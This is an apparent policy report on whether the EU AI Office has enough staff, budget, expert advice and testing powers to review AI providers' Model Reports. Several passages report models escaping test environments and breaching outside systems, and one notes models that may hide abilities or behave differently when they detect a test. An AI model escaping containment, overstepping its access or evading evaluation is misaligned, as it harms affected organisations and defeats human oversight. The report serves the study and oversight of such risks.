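Incident reports are harder to schedule. Under the Code, providers send updates every four weeks, so an incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight documents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during tests (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). What the companies told the Office about these incidents is not public. A reviewer with expertise in cyber-attacks would have had good reason to set aside all other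 work to deal with them.

Help Net Security also describes three channels through which outsiders can contact the Office:

- The complaint tool is for anyone who suspects a violation involving an AI system that the Office supervises. It does not cover the duties of model providers.
- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers of models or of those systems. They can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
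- The downstream channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about the model's provider. They must sign the complaint and give reasons, with evidence if they can.

It is unknown how much material these channels will bring in. The complaint tool is open to the most people and may attract the most messages, but these should go mainly to staff who deal with systems. Whistleblowers could save reviewers time. For example, an engineer who reports that a company left out a bad test result tells the Office where to look in a 200-page document.

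The Office also helps companies and national authorities understand the Act. When the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it listed twelve sets of guidelines in preparation, nearly all on AI systems rather than models. In a July 2026 press release, it still described two of them, on transparency and on the classification of high-risk systems, as drafts. This work falls more on lawyers than on people who test models.

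The Omnibus itself adds the most. In its proposal the Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 would come from within and 38 would be additional. It explained that current staff levels were sufficient only for the existing scope of supervision. The list of tasks is long and includes:

- examining the documentation, training data and, if necessary, the source code of high-risk systems
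- supervising tests in real-world conditions
- dealing with serious incidents and complaints
- checking certain systems before they go on sale
- setting up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under supervision, by 2028

By the Commission's estimate, the Omnibus tasks need more people than verifying every Model Report would in the high case. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the adopted law goes further than the proposal by covering the model developer's whole corporate group. The Office may inspect premises on site or remotely. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, which reduces the Office's load. The Commission must give the Office "adequate" resources, but that term is open to interpretation.

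Two things make this new work less worrying for the review of Model Reports. Much of it is still ahead, because the rules for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028. And the Commission planned to find at least five of the 15 redeployed staff among people with legal and procedural expertise, not among model testers. It also expects supervisors to learn from examining a company's model and products together, which seems plausible for a chatbot and its underlying model. But since August 2026 the Office has had to enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for systems built by the same developer as their underlying model. New bans on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material follow in December. A scandal over a popular chatbot could easily take precedence over a report on a model that has caused no visible harm.

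### Reviews that end after the model has been replaced

The workload varies over the year. Nine reviewers can do about 150 person-days of work in an average month. If four companies released models in the same month and each report took 60 person-days to review, the reviewers would have 240 person-days of work, which would run into the following month even if nothing else arrived.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Four specialists starting on the day Mythos 5.1 was released would have needed all three weeks to read its documentation thoroughly. It is not known whether Anthropic used the 15 extra business days available after an interim report. If it did, the test results for Mythos 5.1 could have arrived on the day Opus 5.5 went on sale. Another 20 business days of testing would have ended in the second half of October.

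A late review can still be useful. Companies often keep selling an older model after they release a new one, and they reuse their arguments in later reports. Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 relied on its finding about Mythos 5.1, so a mistake in the earlier report would matter for the later one. The Framework also tends to outlast any single model, which is a good reason to review it more deeply than a routine update.

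A late review cannot protect people during the weeks before it ends. The delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. If reviewers find a serious flaw in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the Commission can have the model restricted or withdrawn, but copies of an open-weight model will stay in circulation whatever the Commission decides.

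## How many people does the Office have for this work?

When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, about 36 people worked in the AI Safety unit and about 35 in the Regulation and Compliance unit. The other units don't supervise advanced models, so the Office's total of more than 140 staff overstates how many people can review a Model Report.

The Commission rarely publishes figures for individual units, and most of the useful ones come from politicians and journalists. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the AI Act, gave an early count in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) and argued that the Office was far too small. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a total for autumn 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the latest official figures in an answer to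 the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

Three outlets published counts of the units just before enforcement began. The Next Web did so in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article, relays reporting by Politico. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* carries a report by the Cyprus News Agency.

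| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act | Not given | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| End of July 2026 | Not given | 36 | The Next Web |
| End of July 2026 | Not given | 37 | tportal |
| End of July 2026 | Not given | 71, together with the Regulation and Compliance unit | Politis |

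Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI Safety unit, but journalists later counted 36 or 37. Some staff may have left in between. She may also have included people the journalists left out, such as trainees or experts on loan from national governments. Nobody has explained the gap, and 36 is the safer number to use for August 2026.

The number of people working on the Act has probably more than doubled since December 2024, from about 30 to 71, if Voss was counting roughly the same two units. The Office as a whole has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. According to Transformer, it planned in autumn 2025 to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160, but some months into 2026 the total was a little over 140. The Commission still gives "more than 125" on its web page about the Office, although that page mentions a political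 agreement of May 2026.

### Who they are

According to Virkkunen's answer, most members of the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has 40 people, so "most" could mean anywhere from 21 to 39. Müller had asked about the Office's technical capacity after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, which may be why Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity. There is no public figure for how many of the staff know about biological weapons or manipulation, two of the four risks that every Model Report must cover.

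The Commission does not name junior officials, but a few members of the unit are known. Its first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Wout Schellaert, who had tested the safety of OpenAI's models as a contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025 and has since left. People like these could find the weak points in a company's risk assessment. They may not be typical, though, because the press probably names the staff with the most impressive careers.

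Matthieu Delescluse has headed the unit since January 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported his appointment in December 2025. The post had been vacant since the Commission set up the Office in June 2024, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, managed the unit in the meantime. The unit therefore had no permanent head while experts drafted the Code of Practice, or during the first five months in which providers had obligations to the Commission.

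Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. He has spent most of his career in the Commission, working on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funds. He will have to rely on his staff to judge whether a model was tested well. But as a veteran official, he is better placed than a newly arrived researcher to get a request for information or a proposed fine through the Commission.

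### 38 more people, or 40?

In July 2026, the Associated Press reported that the Office was expanding "with an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The same month, the Commission advertised about 40 contract posts. The two figures probably cover mostly the same jobs, so adding them would overstate the number of new staff.

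The number 38 matches the Commission's estimate of the additional staff it would need for the AI Omnibus tasks, which appears in a financial statement published by the Council of the EU. Shortly before the proposal, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office would hire 53 people, but that figure included the 15 it planned to move from other work.

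All 38 would be either contract agents, who are temporary Commission employees, or national experts on loan. That fits the advertised posts, which are all for contract agents. McNeil doesn't say where the 38 comes from, and the Commission doesn't mention the Omnibus estimate in its advertisement, so the link is an inference. The few extra posts might replace people who leave.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for both the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. It describes four kinds of job but doesn't say how many of each there will be:

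- Technology specialists would build tests, run evaluations of models and investigate possible breaches of the Act.
- Legal officers would work on investigations, guidelines and secondary legislation.
- Operations specialists would keep track of each company, sort incoming messages and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines.
- Paralegals would manage case files and do preliminary reviews of documents.

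Staff in all four jobs could help with Model Reports. A paralegal or an operations specialist could check that a report is complete, which would free the specialists to judge its reasoning. But only the technology specialists could judge whether a test of biological capabilities supports the company's claims. If the Commission divided the posts evenly among the four jobs, it would hire ten technology specialists. It lists ten sub-profiles for that job, from AI security to forecasting and computing hardware, and only one calls for expertise in the risks themselves.

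None of these people is likely to start before 2027. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, and the Commission expects the vacancies to arise "over the year 2027". It reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, which depends on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any hires from this call. The Office might sooner fill a separate post for a legal officer in the Regulation and Compliance unit, which had an application deadline in August.

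This is later than the Commission first planned. Its financial statement budgeted for 48 contract agents and national experts, including staff it would move from other work, during six months of 2026. The delay may not matter much for the Omnibus tasks, since many have not begun, but it matters more if the new staff were expected to relieve the AI Safety unit this year.

The Commission wanted the 38 extra staff for the Omnibus tasks, not for reading Model Reports. If the 40 posts are the same ones and the new staff work only on the Omnibus tasks, the number of people available for Model Reports will not rise. It could fall, because the Commission also planned to move 15 existing staff to those tasks. The division is unlikely to be so strict, because the technology specialists' duties include evaluating general-purpose models, and the Commission says it will assign people according to their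 strengths and the Office's "evolving needs". But the new staff can help with Model Reports only if more urgent work on chatbots and deepfakes leaves them time.

### The budget

Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million and says that the UK institute began with £100 million, more than twice as much. The two figures can't be compared as annual budgets, because the British one is start-up money and Transformer doesn't say what period the European one covers.

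Because the Office is part of DG CONNECT, its money is spread over several lines of the EU budget. Among the 53 people covered by the financial statement for the Omnibus, officials are paid from the Commission's administrative budget and contract agents from Digital Europe, an EU programme that funds digital technology. The Commission put the total cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. It planned to find the money for the contract agents and national experts within Digital Europe, and in 2027 from the programme's AI funds, so their pay would reduce what the EU spends on promoting AI.

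In the same statement, the Commission budgeted about €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract agents and national experts, or roughly €101,000 each. It budgeted €940,000 for five officials, or €188,000 each. This difference in cost may help explain why the Office relies so heavily on temporary staff.

### Why hiring is slow

The Office offered legal and policy officers about €4,100 to €8,600 a month in December 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). In the Office's 2025 job advertisements, Transformer found lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, at least eight times the top of that range.

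The Office can't do much to close the pay gap. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), the notice for the legal officer job, explains that a recruit's grade depends on previous experience, under rules that apply to contract agents generally. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that such pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The UK institute can't match the companies' pay either, but it can pay more than a normal civil service job does.

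Contracts are also short. A new contract agent gets one year, the first nine months on probation, and the Commission can extend the contract to a maximum of six years. A contract agent hired in early 2025 will have to leave by early 2031 or find a different kind of post. The best reviewers of Model Reports will probably be those who have followed a company through many models, and the rules mean most of them will eventually leave. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that follows the Office closely, told reporters that the Office needs secure contracts and direct channels of communication as well as competitive pay.

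Hiring at the Office takes many months. The Office's first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. More than eight months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) still described that recruitment as under way. The Commission eventually hired 27 technology specialists from two rounds that year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

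The 2026 call follows a similar process. Candidates register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office, and the most promising may have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. The selected candidate then needs a medical check. If the Commission works at the same pace as in 2024, some applicants who applied by September 2026 will still be waiting in late May 2027.

Contract agents must also be EU citizens with a good knowledge of two official EU languages. The citizenship rule excludes most people who test advanced models for a living, because the main developers and the UK institute are outside the Union. The UK institute considers nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, called the pool of European AI talent "very small" and said that many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

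It is less clear whether the Commission also delays hiring to balance nationalities. Transformer reports that pressure to balance the 27 member states has slowed hiring, but Baneth thought balance was a political preference, not a fixed requirement. The formal evidence is weak, since the Commission's notice for the legal officer post encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. An informal preference could still delay a decision between two good candidates, but it probably matters less than the citizenship rule, which removes candidates before anyone reads their applications.

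Vacant senior posts made this harder. For a year and a half, researchers considering the AI Safety unit could not know who would lead it. The Office also took more than a year to appoint a Lead Scientific Adviser. Meanwhile, it was losing staff it had trained, and at least two people moved to the UK institute in 2025.

### How many would be enough?

The most quoted target comes from Voss, who wrote in December 2024 that the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit should have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. Seven months after that deadline, they had 71. To justify the number, Voss pointed to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff, and asked for "the same ambition". He also noted that the UK institute had over 150. He did not base the target on an estimate of how long the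 work would take.

Voss's comparison with Britain is also less fair than it looks. He wrote that the UK had five times the EU's capacity, but he compared the institute's whole staff of 150, some of whom must have been managers and administrators, with only the 30 people in Brussels who worked on the Act. His complaint that the Commission had fallen behind its own plans was fair, though. In December 2023 it had promised 80 additional staff for the Act, and a year later only about 30 people were working on it.

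If the Office needs 200 people, finding the missing 129 would be much harder than paying for them. At the Commission's rate of about €101,000 each, they would cost about €13 million a year, not counting the computers they would need. The Office needed two rounds of recruitment to hire 27 technology specialists.

Christoph reports in *Lawfare* that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He doesn't give the calculation behind the number, so it is hard to tell whether Pour Demain counted tasks or compared institutions. The target is lower than Voss's and has a later deadline, but it covers less work, because the Regulation and Compliance unit also deals with rules on AI systems. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would then take a net gain of about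 16 people a year, and more if many of the 111 spend their time on AI systems.

Five MEPs from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's "resourcing trajectory" did not seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. The signatories were Voss, Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Kristian Vigenin. The letter is good evidence that concern about staffing is not confined to one party, but it adds little evidence about how many people the work requires. The Next Web, which quotes the letter, mentions no number in it, and one of the five had already been asking for 200 people.

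The foreign and domestic comparisons give only a rough idea of scale. The UK institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. That is at least twice the whole AI Safety unit. But the institute studies and tests models and has no AI law to enforce. It doesn't have to check Model Reports against a Code or prepare a case that would hold up in the Court of Justice. Its technical headcount is a better guide to the staff needed to test models in depth than to the staff needed to review documentation of tests that others have run.

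The Digital Services Act team's legal work is closer to the AI Office's, but its figure of 200 staff was a target for the end of 2025. The team also started with advantages that the AI Office lacks. It could draw on years of experience in enforcing competition law, as Christoph notes, and its work is more familiar to lawyers. An official can see a misleading button on a shopping site without special equipment, whereas a model's ability to help with a weapon shows up only in difficult tests.

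None of these benchmarks is based on the documents the Office has to review. A unit of 36 should be able to supply the nine reviewers needed to read 30 reports a year thoroughly, even if half its staff are busy with other work. Verifying the results would take 30 reviewers, so nearly everyone in the unit, including the managers, would have to do nothing else.

The Commission has not publicly claimed that 36 people are enough. When Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen cited the staff numbers and help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. ENISA's help is useful for cyber-attacks, but not for the other three compulsory risks. Mandatory requests also bring in more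 material for the same people to read.

In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission said that existing staff were enough for existing tasks, which is the closest it has come to defending its staffing numbers. The remark deserves some weight, because the Commission was asking for new people at the time and had no reason to exaggerate how well staffed the Office already was. But the Commission made it in a budget document, nine months before the Office could compel anyone to answer, and did not show how it had reached that conclusion.

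## What do the Scientific Panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser add?

The AI Safety unit can draw on scientific expertise from outside its own staff. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the Office, and the Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026. That summer the Office gained a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Panel includes leading researchers, but its members have other jobs and no general right under the rules to read Model Reports.

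### Who sits on the Panel

Under the Act, the Commission chooses the experts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The Panel can have at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway should each have one to three nationals on the Panel, if qualified people apply and the Panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

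Of the 60 members on the European Commission's list, 49 come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have three. The other 11 include Americans, Britons and Canadians, whom the Office could not hire as contract agents unless they also held an EU passport. The quota is based on nationality rather than workplace, so three members from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany are listed under Egypt, Ukraine and China and don't use up any of Germany's places.

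The Panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the University of Cambridge, three members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to belong to it. Most of the Panel's 60 members work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice, are both on the Panel. They know what the drafters wanted from a Model Report, but they may be slower than others to notice faults in the Code.

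The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its impacts, and expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse and deployment risks
- offensive cyber operations
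- the security of the developers themselves
- risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies, such as deception
- measuring the computation used in training

The Scientific Panel's fields of expertise cover all four risks that every Model Report must address. But one field, misuse and deployment, ranges from biological weapons to discrimination. The Commission publishes the members' biographies but doesn't sort them by field, so readers can't tell from the total of 60 how many members could judge a company's claims about biological weapons.

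### Company ties, secrecy and pay

The regulation forbids panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one if this could affect their independence. The call for applicants is stricter on paper, since it rules out any job or contract with a provider from the day of application.

Applicants to the Panel had to declare jobs, consultancies, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, including funding that went to their institution, as well as current investments above a set value. On a plain reading, the rules require applicants to disclose past ties but don't ban them, so a former employee of an AI company can join the Panel, and so can a professor whose university takes a company's money. The Commission publishes the declarations, and the Panel's secretariat has to manage any conflicts. A ban on all past ties would probably have excluded many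 of the people who know most about how companies test their models.

Panel members must sign a confidentiality declaration and follow the Commission's rules on classified information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

The Commission pays panel members only when it appoints them to a task the Office has requested, either to lead the work as rapporteur or to contribute to it. Other members can claim travel expenses. Members who prepare a warning on their own initiative therefore seem to do so unpaid. This gives members a financial reason to prefer the questions the Office wants answered.

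### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert lets the Panel raise a concern that the Office has not asked about. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the grounds and contents, and the implementing regulation sets out the procedure:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without the Office's permission. They need "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.
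2. The alert must name a contact point at the provider and describe the facts and the Panel's reasons. It must also include any other information that the Panel considers relevant, such as evidence it has gathered itself. If at least three members ask, the chair may request a hearing with outsiders.
3. A simple majority of the members must approve the alert. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes.
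4. The Panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it asks the Panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
5. The Office either acts or closes the alert. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel to advise on the measures.

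The two weeks cover only the decision whether to act, and an investigation could take much longer. The Office can also decide not to act, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

An alert can matter most for a model below the computing threshold, because the Commission may then designate the model as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Office can investigate models already in that class without an alert, so for them an alert mainly adds a deadline and some pressure.

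An alert from the Panel would put more pressure on the Office if it had to be public. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the Panel's request for a provider's documents, and it reports regularly to the Board on such decisions. The regulation contains no similar requirement for closing an alert. It also requires the secretariat to publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but this rule doesn't mention alerts, so the Office could apparently close one without the public ever learning of it.

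There is no public record of any alert so far. The European Commission's account of the Panel's 23 November 2026 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. According to the account, the Panel was still working out the scope of its first tasks, so a secret alert seems unlikely.

### Can members read Model Reports?

A few members of the Scientific Panel can access the reports that companies send under the Code, if the Office agrees. Neither Article 68 nor the implementing regulation gives the Panel standing access to them.

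A rapporteur who needs a provider's documents can ask the Office to have the Commission request them, if at least a third of the Panel's members (20 when the Panel is full) authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The Office then has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account.

If the Office agrees and the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, through a secure system and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the readers will keep them confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

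This procedure covers documents that the Commission requests because the Panel asked it to. A Model Report that the Office already holds doesn't quite fit, though the Commission could presumably request it again in order to share it. The regulation does not specify whether the Office may show an existing report to a rapporteur working on a task the Office assigned. The members' duty of confidentiality would make this easier to defend, but a company could object that it bypasses the special procedure. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is a separate role with its own access to the model.

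The limits on access would make it hard to base an alert on confidential evidence. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors. Even if all three voted for an alert, 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who had not seen the documents and had to rely on what the three were allowed to tell them.

The Panel can instead work from public sources, such as system cards and tests of publicly available models. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found a questionable test on RNA design without access to Anthropic's files. Several Panel members could probably do similar work, but they could not compare a company's public claims with what it told the Office in confidence.

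### How much work can 60 advisers do?

The Commission expects members to attend meetings regularly and comment on drafts, but it has not set a number of days. If each member gave ten days a year, the Panel would supply 600 person-days, the same as three full-time reviewers. In theory, that would be enough to judge the reasoning of ten Model Reports thoroughly, at 60 person-days each.

In practice, very few people would do the work. Reviewing one report would take three members about 20 working days each, on top of their normal jobs. The Office also has to share the Panel with national authorities, which can ask for its help in supervising AI systems. The Office could plausibly commission a few reviews a year, perhaps of the most difficult reports, but its permanent staff will have to read the rest. Members who cannot see the reports can help those staff with general knowledge but cannot replace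 them.

That knowledge can still improve a review. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, the Panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed. An expert may need only an hour to think of a question that an official would miss, and the company then does the work of answering it. The Commission does not say which questions came from the Panel, so it's hard to tell how much the experts improved the requests.

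The Panel can also advise on test methods and templates, which could save time on every later report. In November its members discussed possible work on evaluations and on all four risks that providers must assess.

Most of this help came too late for the first year of the rules. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed them in mid-September. It named the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), more than eight months after applications closed and ten months after providers' duties began. The Panel held its first meeting shortly before the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The members first met in person on 23 November, when almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed.

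During that first year, companies were already submitting Frameworks and Model Reports, and the Office was still developing its review practices. Independent experts could have helped set a higher standard then.

### Criticism of the design

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proposed streamlining the Office, the AI Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum (which represents industry, civil society and academia) to remove redundancies. The bodies are still working out how to cooperate. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Panel's leaders explored "synergies" with the Forum on 16 November and with the Board two days later. Some overlap in general advice seems likely, but it matters less for Model Reports, because neither the Board nor the Forum exists to supply specialists in testing models.

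Novelli and colleagues also preferred a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more arm's-length agencies. The Panel is much less separate from the Commission than such agencies would be. The Commission selects its members and appoints its chair on the members' recommendation. The Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. The Office also controls access to providers' documents and decides what to do about an alert. Members may not take instructions from anyone, so they can criticise the Office freely, but they depend on it for the evidence they would need to show that it had missed something.

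The main argument for the Panel is that experts are scarce. Marcelin describes it as a way to centralise expertise for the Office and the national authorities, which would otherwise have to compete for the same people. It also suits researchers who would not move to Brussels for a one-year contract but might give the Office a few days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports Farrell's proposal to combine British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers, partly by strengthening the Panel. He noted that the UK institute had published cyber tests within six days during the debate over Anthropic's Mythos model, but depended on developers' goodwill.

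Better advice would not establish whether a company's results are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The structure that the Commission announced for the Office on 29 May 2024 included an adviser on the scientific approach, according to Euronews (2024). Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported three weeks later that the post was vacant. It was still vacant in December 2025, as Bertuzzi noted, and the Commission did not announce Abate's appointment until about the beginning of August 2026. The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for its first 26 months.

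The Commission at one point looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own officials, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the necessary credentials and warned that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. The Commission eventually chose an outside scientist, but only after the Office had recruited its first technology specialists.

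Abate is a professor of verification and control. Verification means establishing, often by mathematical proof, that a system stays within set limits. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he studies stochastic systems, whose behaviour depends partly on chance. A specialist in verification should be good at spotting claims that go beyond their evidence, but Model Reports rely mostly on experiments rather than proofs.

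The Lead Scientific Adviser's job may be broader than the one the Commission first advertised. According to the advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would "particularly focus" on testing and evaluating models, in close collaboration with the AI Safety unit. According to the August 2026 announcement, he will support the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, "including innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". The order in which a press release lists duties is weak evidence of their priority, but any time he spends promoting the use of AI will leave him less for the Safety unit. Neither the Commission nor Oxford says how he will divide his time, or whether the post is full-time.

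Abate was also one of the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. The Commission's list still included him on 5 November, though it may be out of date. If he holds both positions, he advises the Office from the inside while sitting on a body that is supposed to advise it independently. The independence rules deal with ties to AI companies and do not clearly forbid this. As an adviser, he can presumably read Model Reports without going through the Panel's procedure. However, he could thoroughly review only about three a year, even if he did nothing else.

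## Can the Office test a model itself?

The law lets the Commission order a provider to open a model to outside testers, with as much access as the company's own staff have. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power since gaining it in August 2026. ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, did begin testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 around the start of that September, but it took months to agree on terms with the company.

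Without tests of its own, the Office depends on evidence the provider selected, and an official who suspects a test was too easy can't run a harder one. Occasional tests by the Office could also improve the reports that nobody verifies, because a company that expects someone to repeat its tests has more reason to describe them accurately.

### How an evaluation would work

The Office can open an evaluation if it doubts a provider's compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board but doesn't need the Board's agreement. Under the version of Article 92 published by the European Commission, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to the model. This could keep testers from repeating work that the company has already done well.

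The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. The access may include:

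- an API, through which testers send the model questions and tasks
- internal access, up to everything the company's employees can use
- the source code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training)
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working

An API is enough to repeat most ordinary tests. Deeper access matters when testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability or behaving differently because it has detected a test. The provider must also remove constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation. That probably includes safety filters, since testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question about pathogens.

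The Commission can order the company to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the company could read their questions, work out what the Office suspected and train later models to do well on the same test.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to test a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

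Neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules set a deadline for the whole evaluation, and a provider can ask for more time to give access. If we guess that the consultation and decision would take two weeks, access four weeks and testing 20 business days, the Office would have results after about ten weeks. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in less than ten weeks.

The same regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it finishes its work, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

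### Who would do the testing

The AI Safety unit has technical staff who could run an evaluation, but the same people review documents and handle incidents, so the Commission also pays for outside help. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical support on systemic risks (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). The tender notice links the work to the Commission's tasks of monitoring compliance and evaluating models.

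The tender has six lots, five of which deal with particular risks. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the values of four lots:

| Lot | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Not clear |
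| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not clear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |

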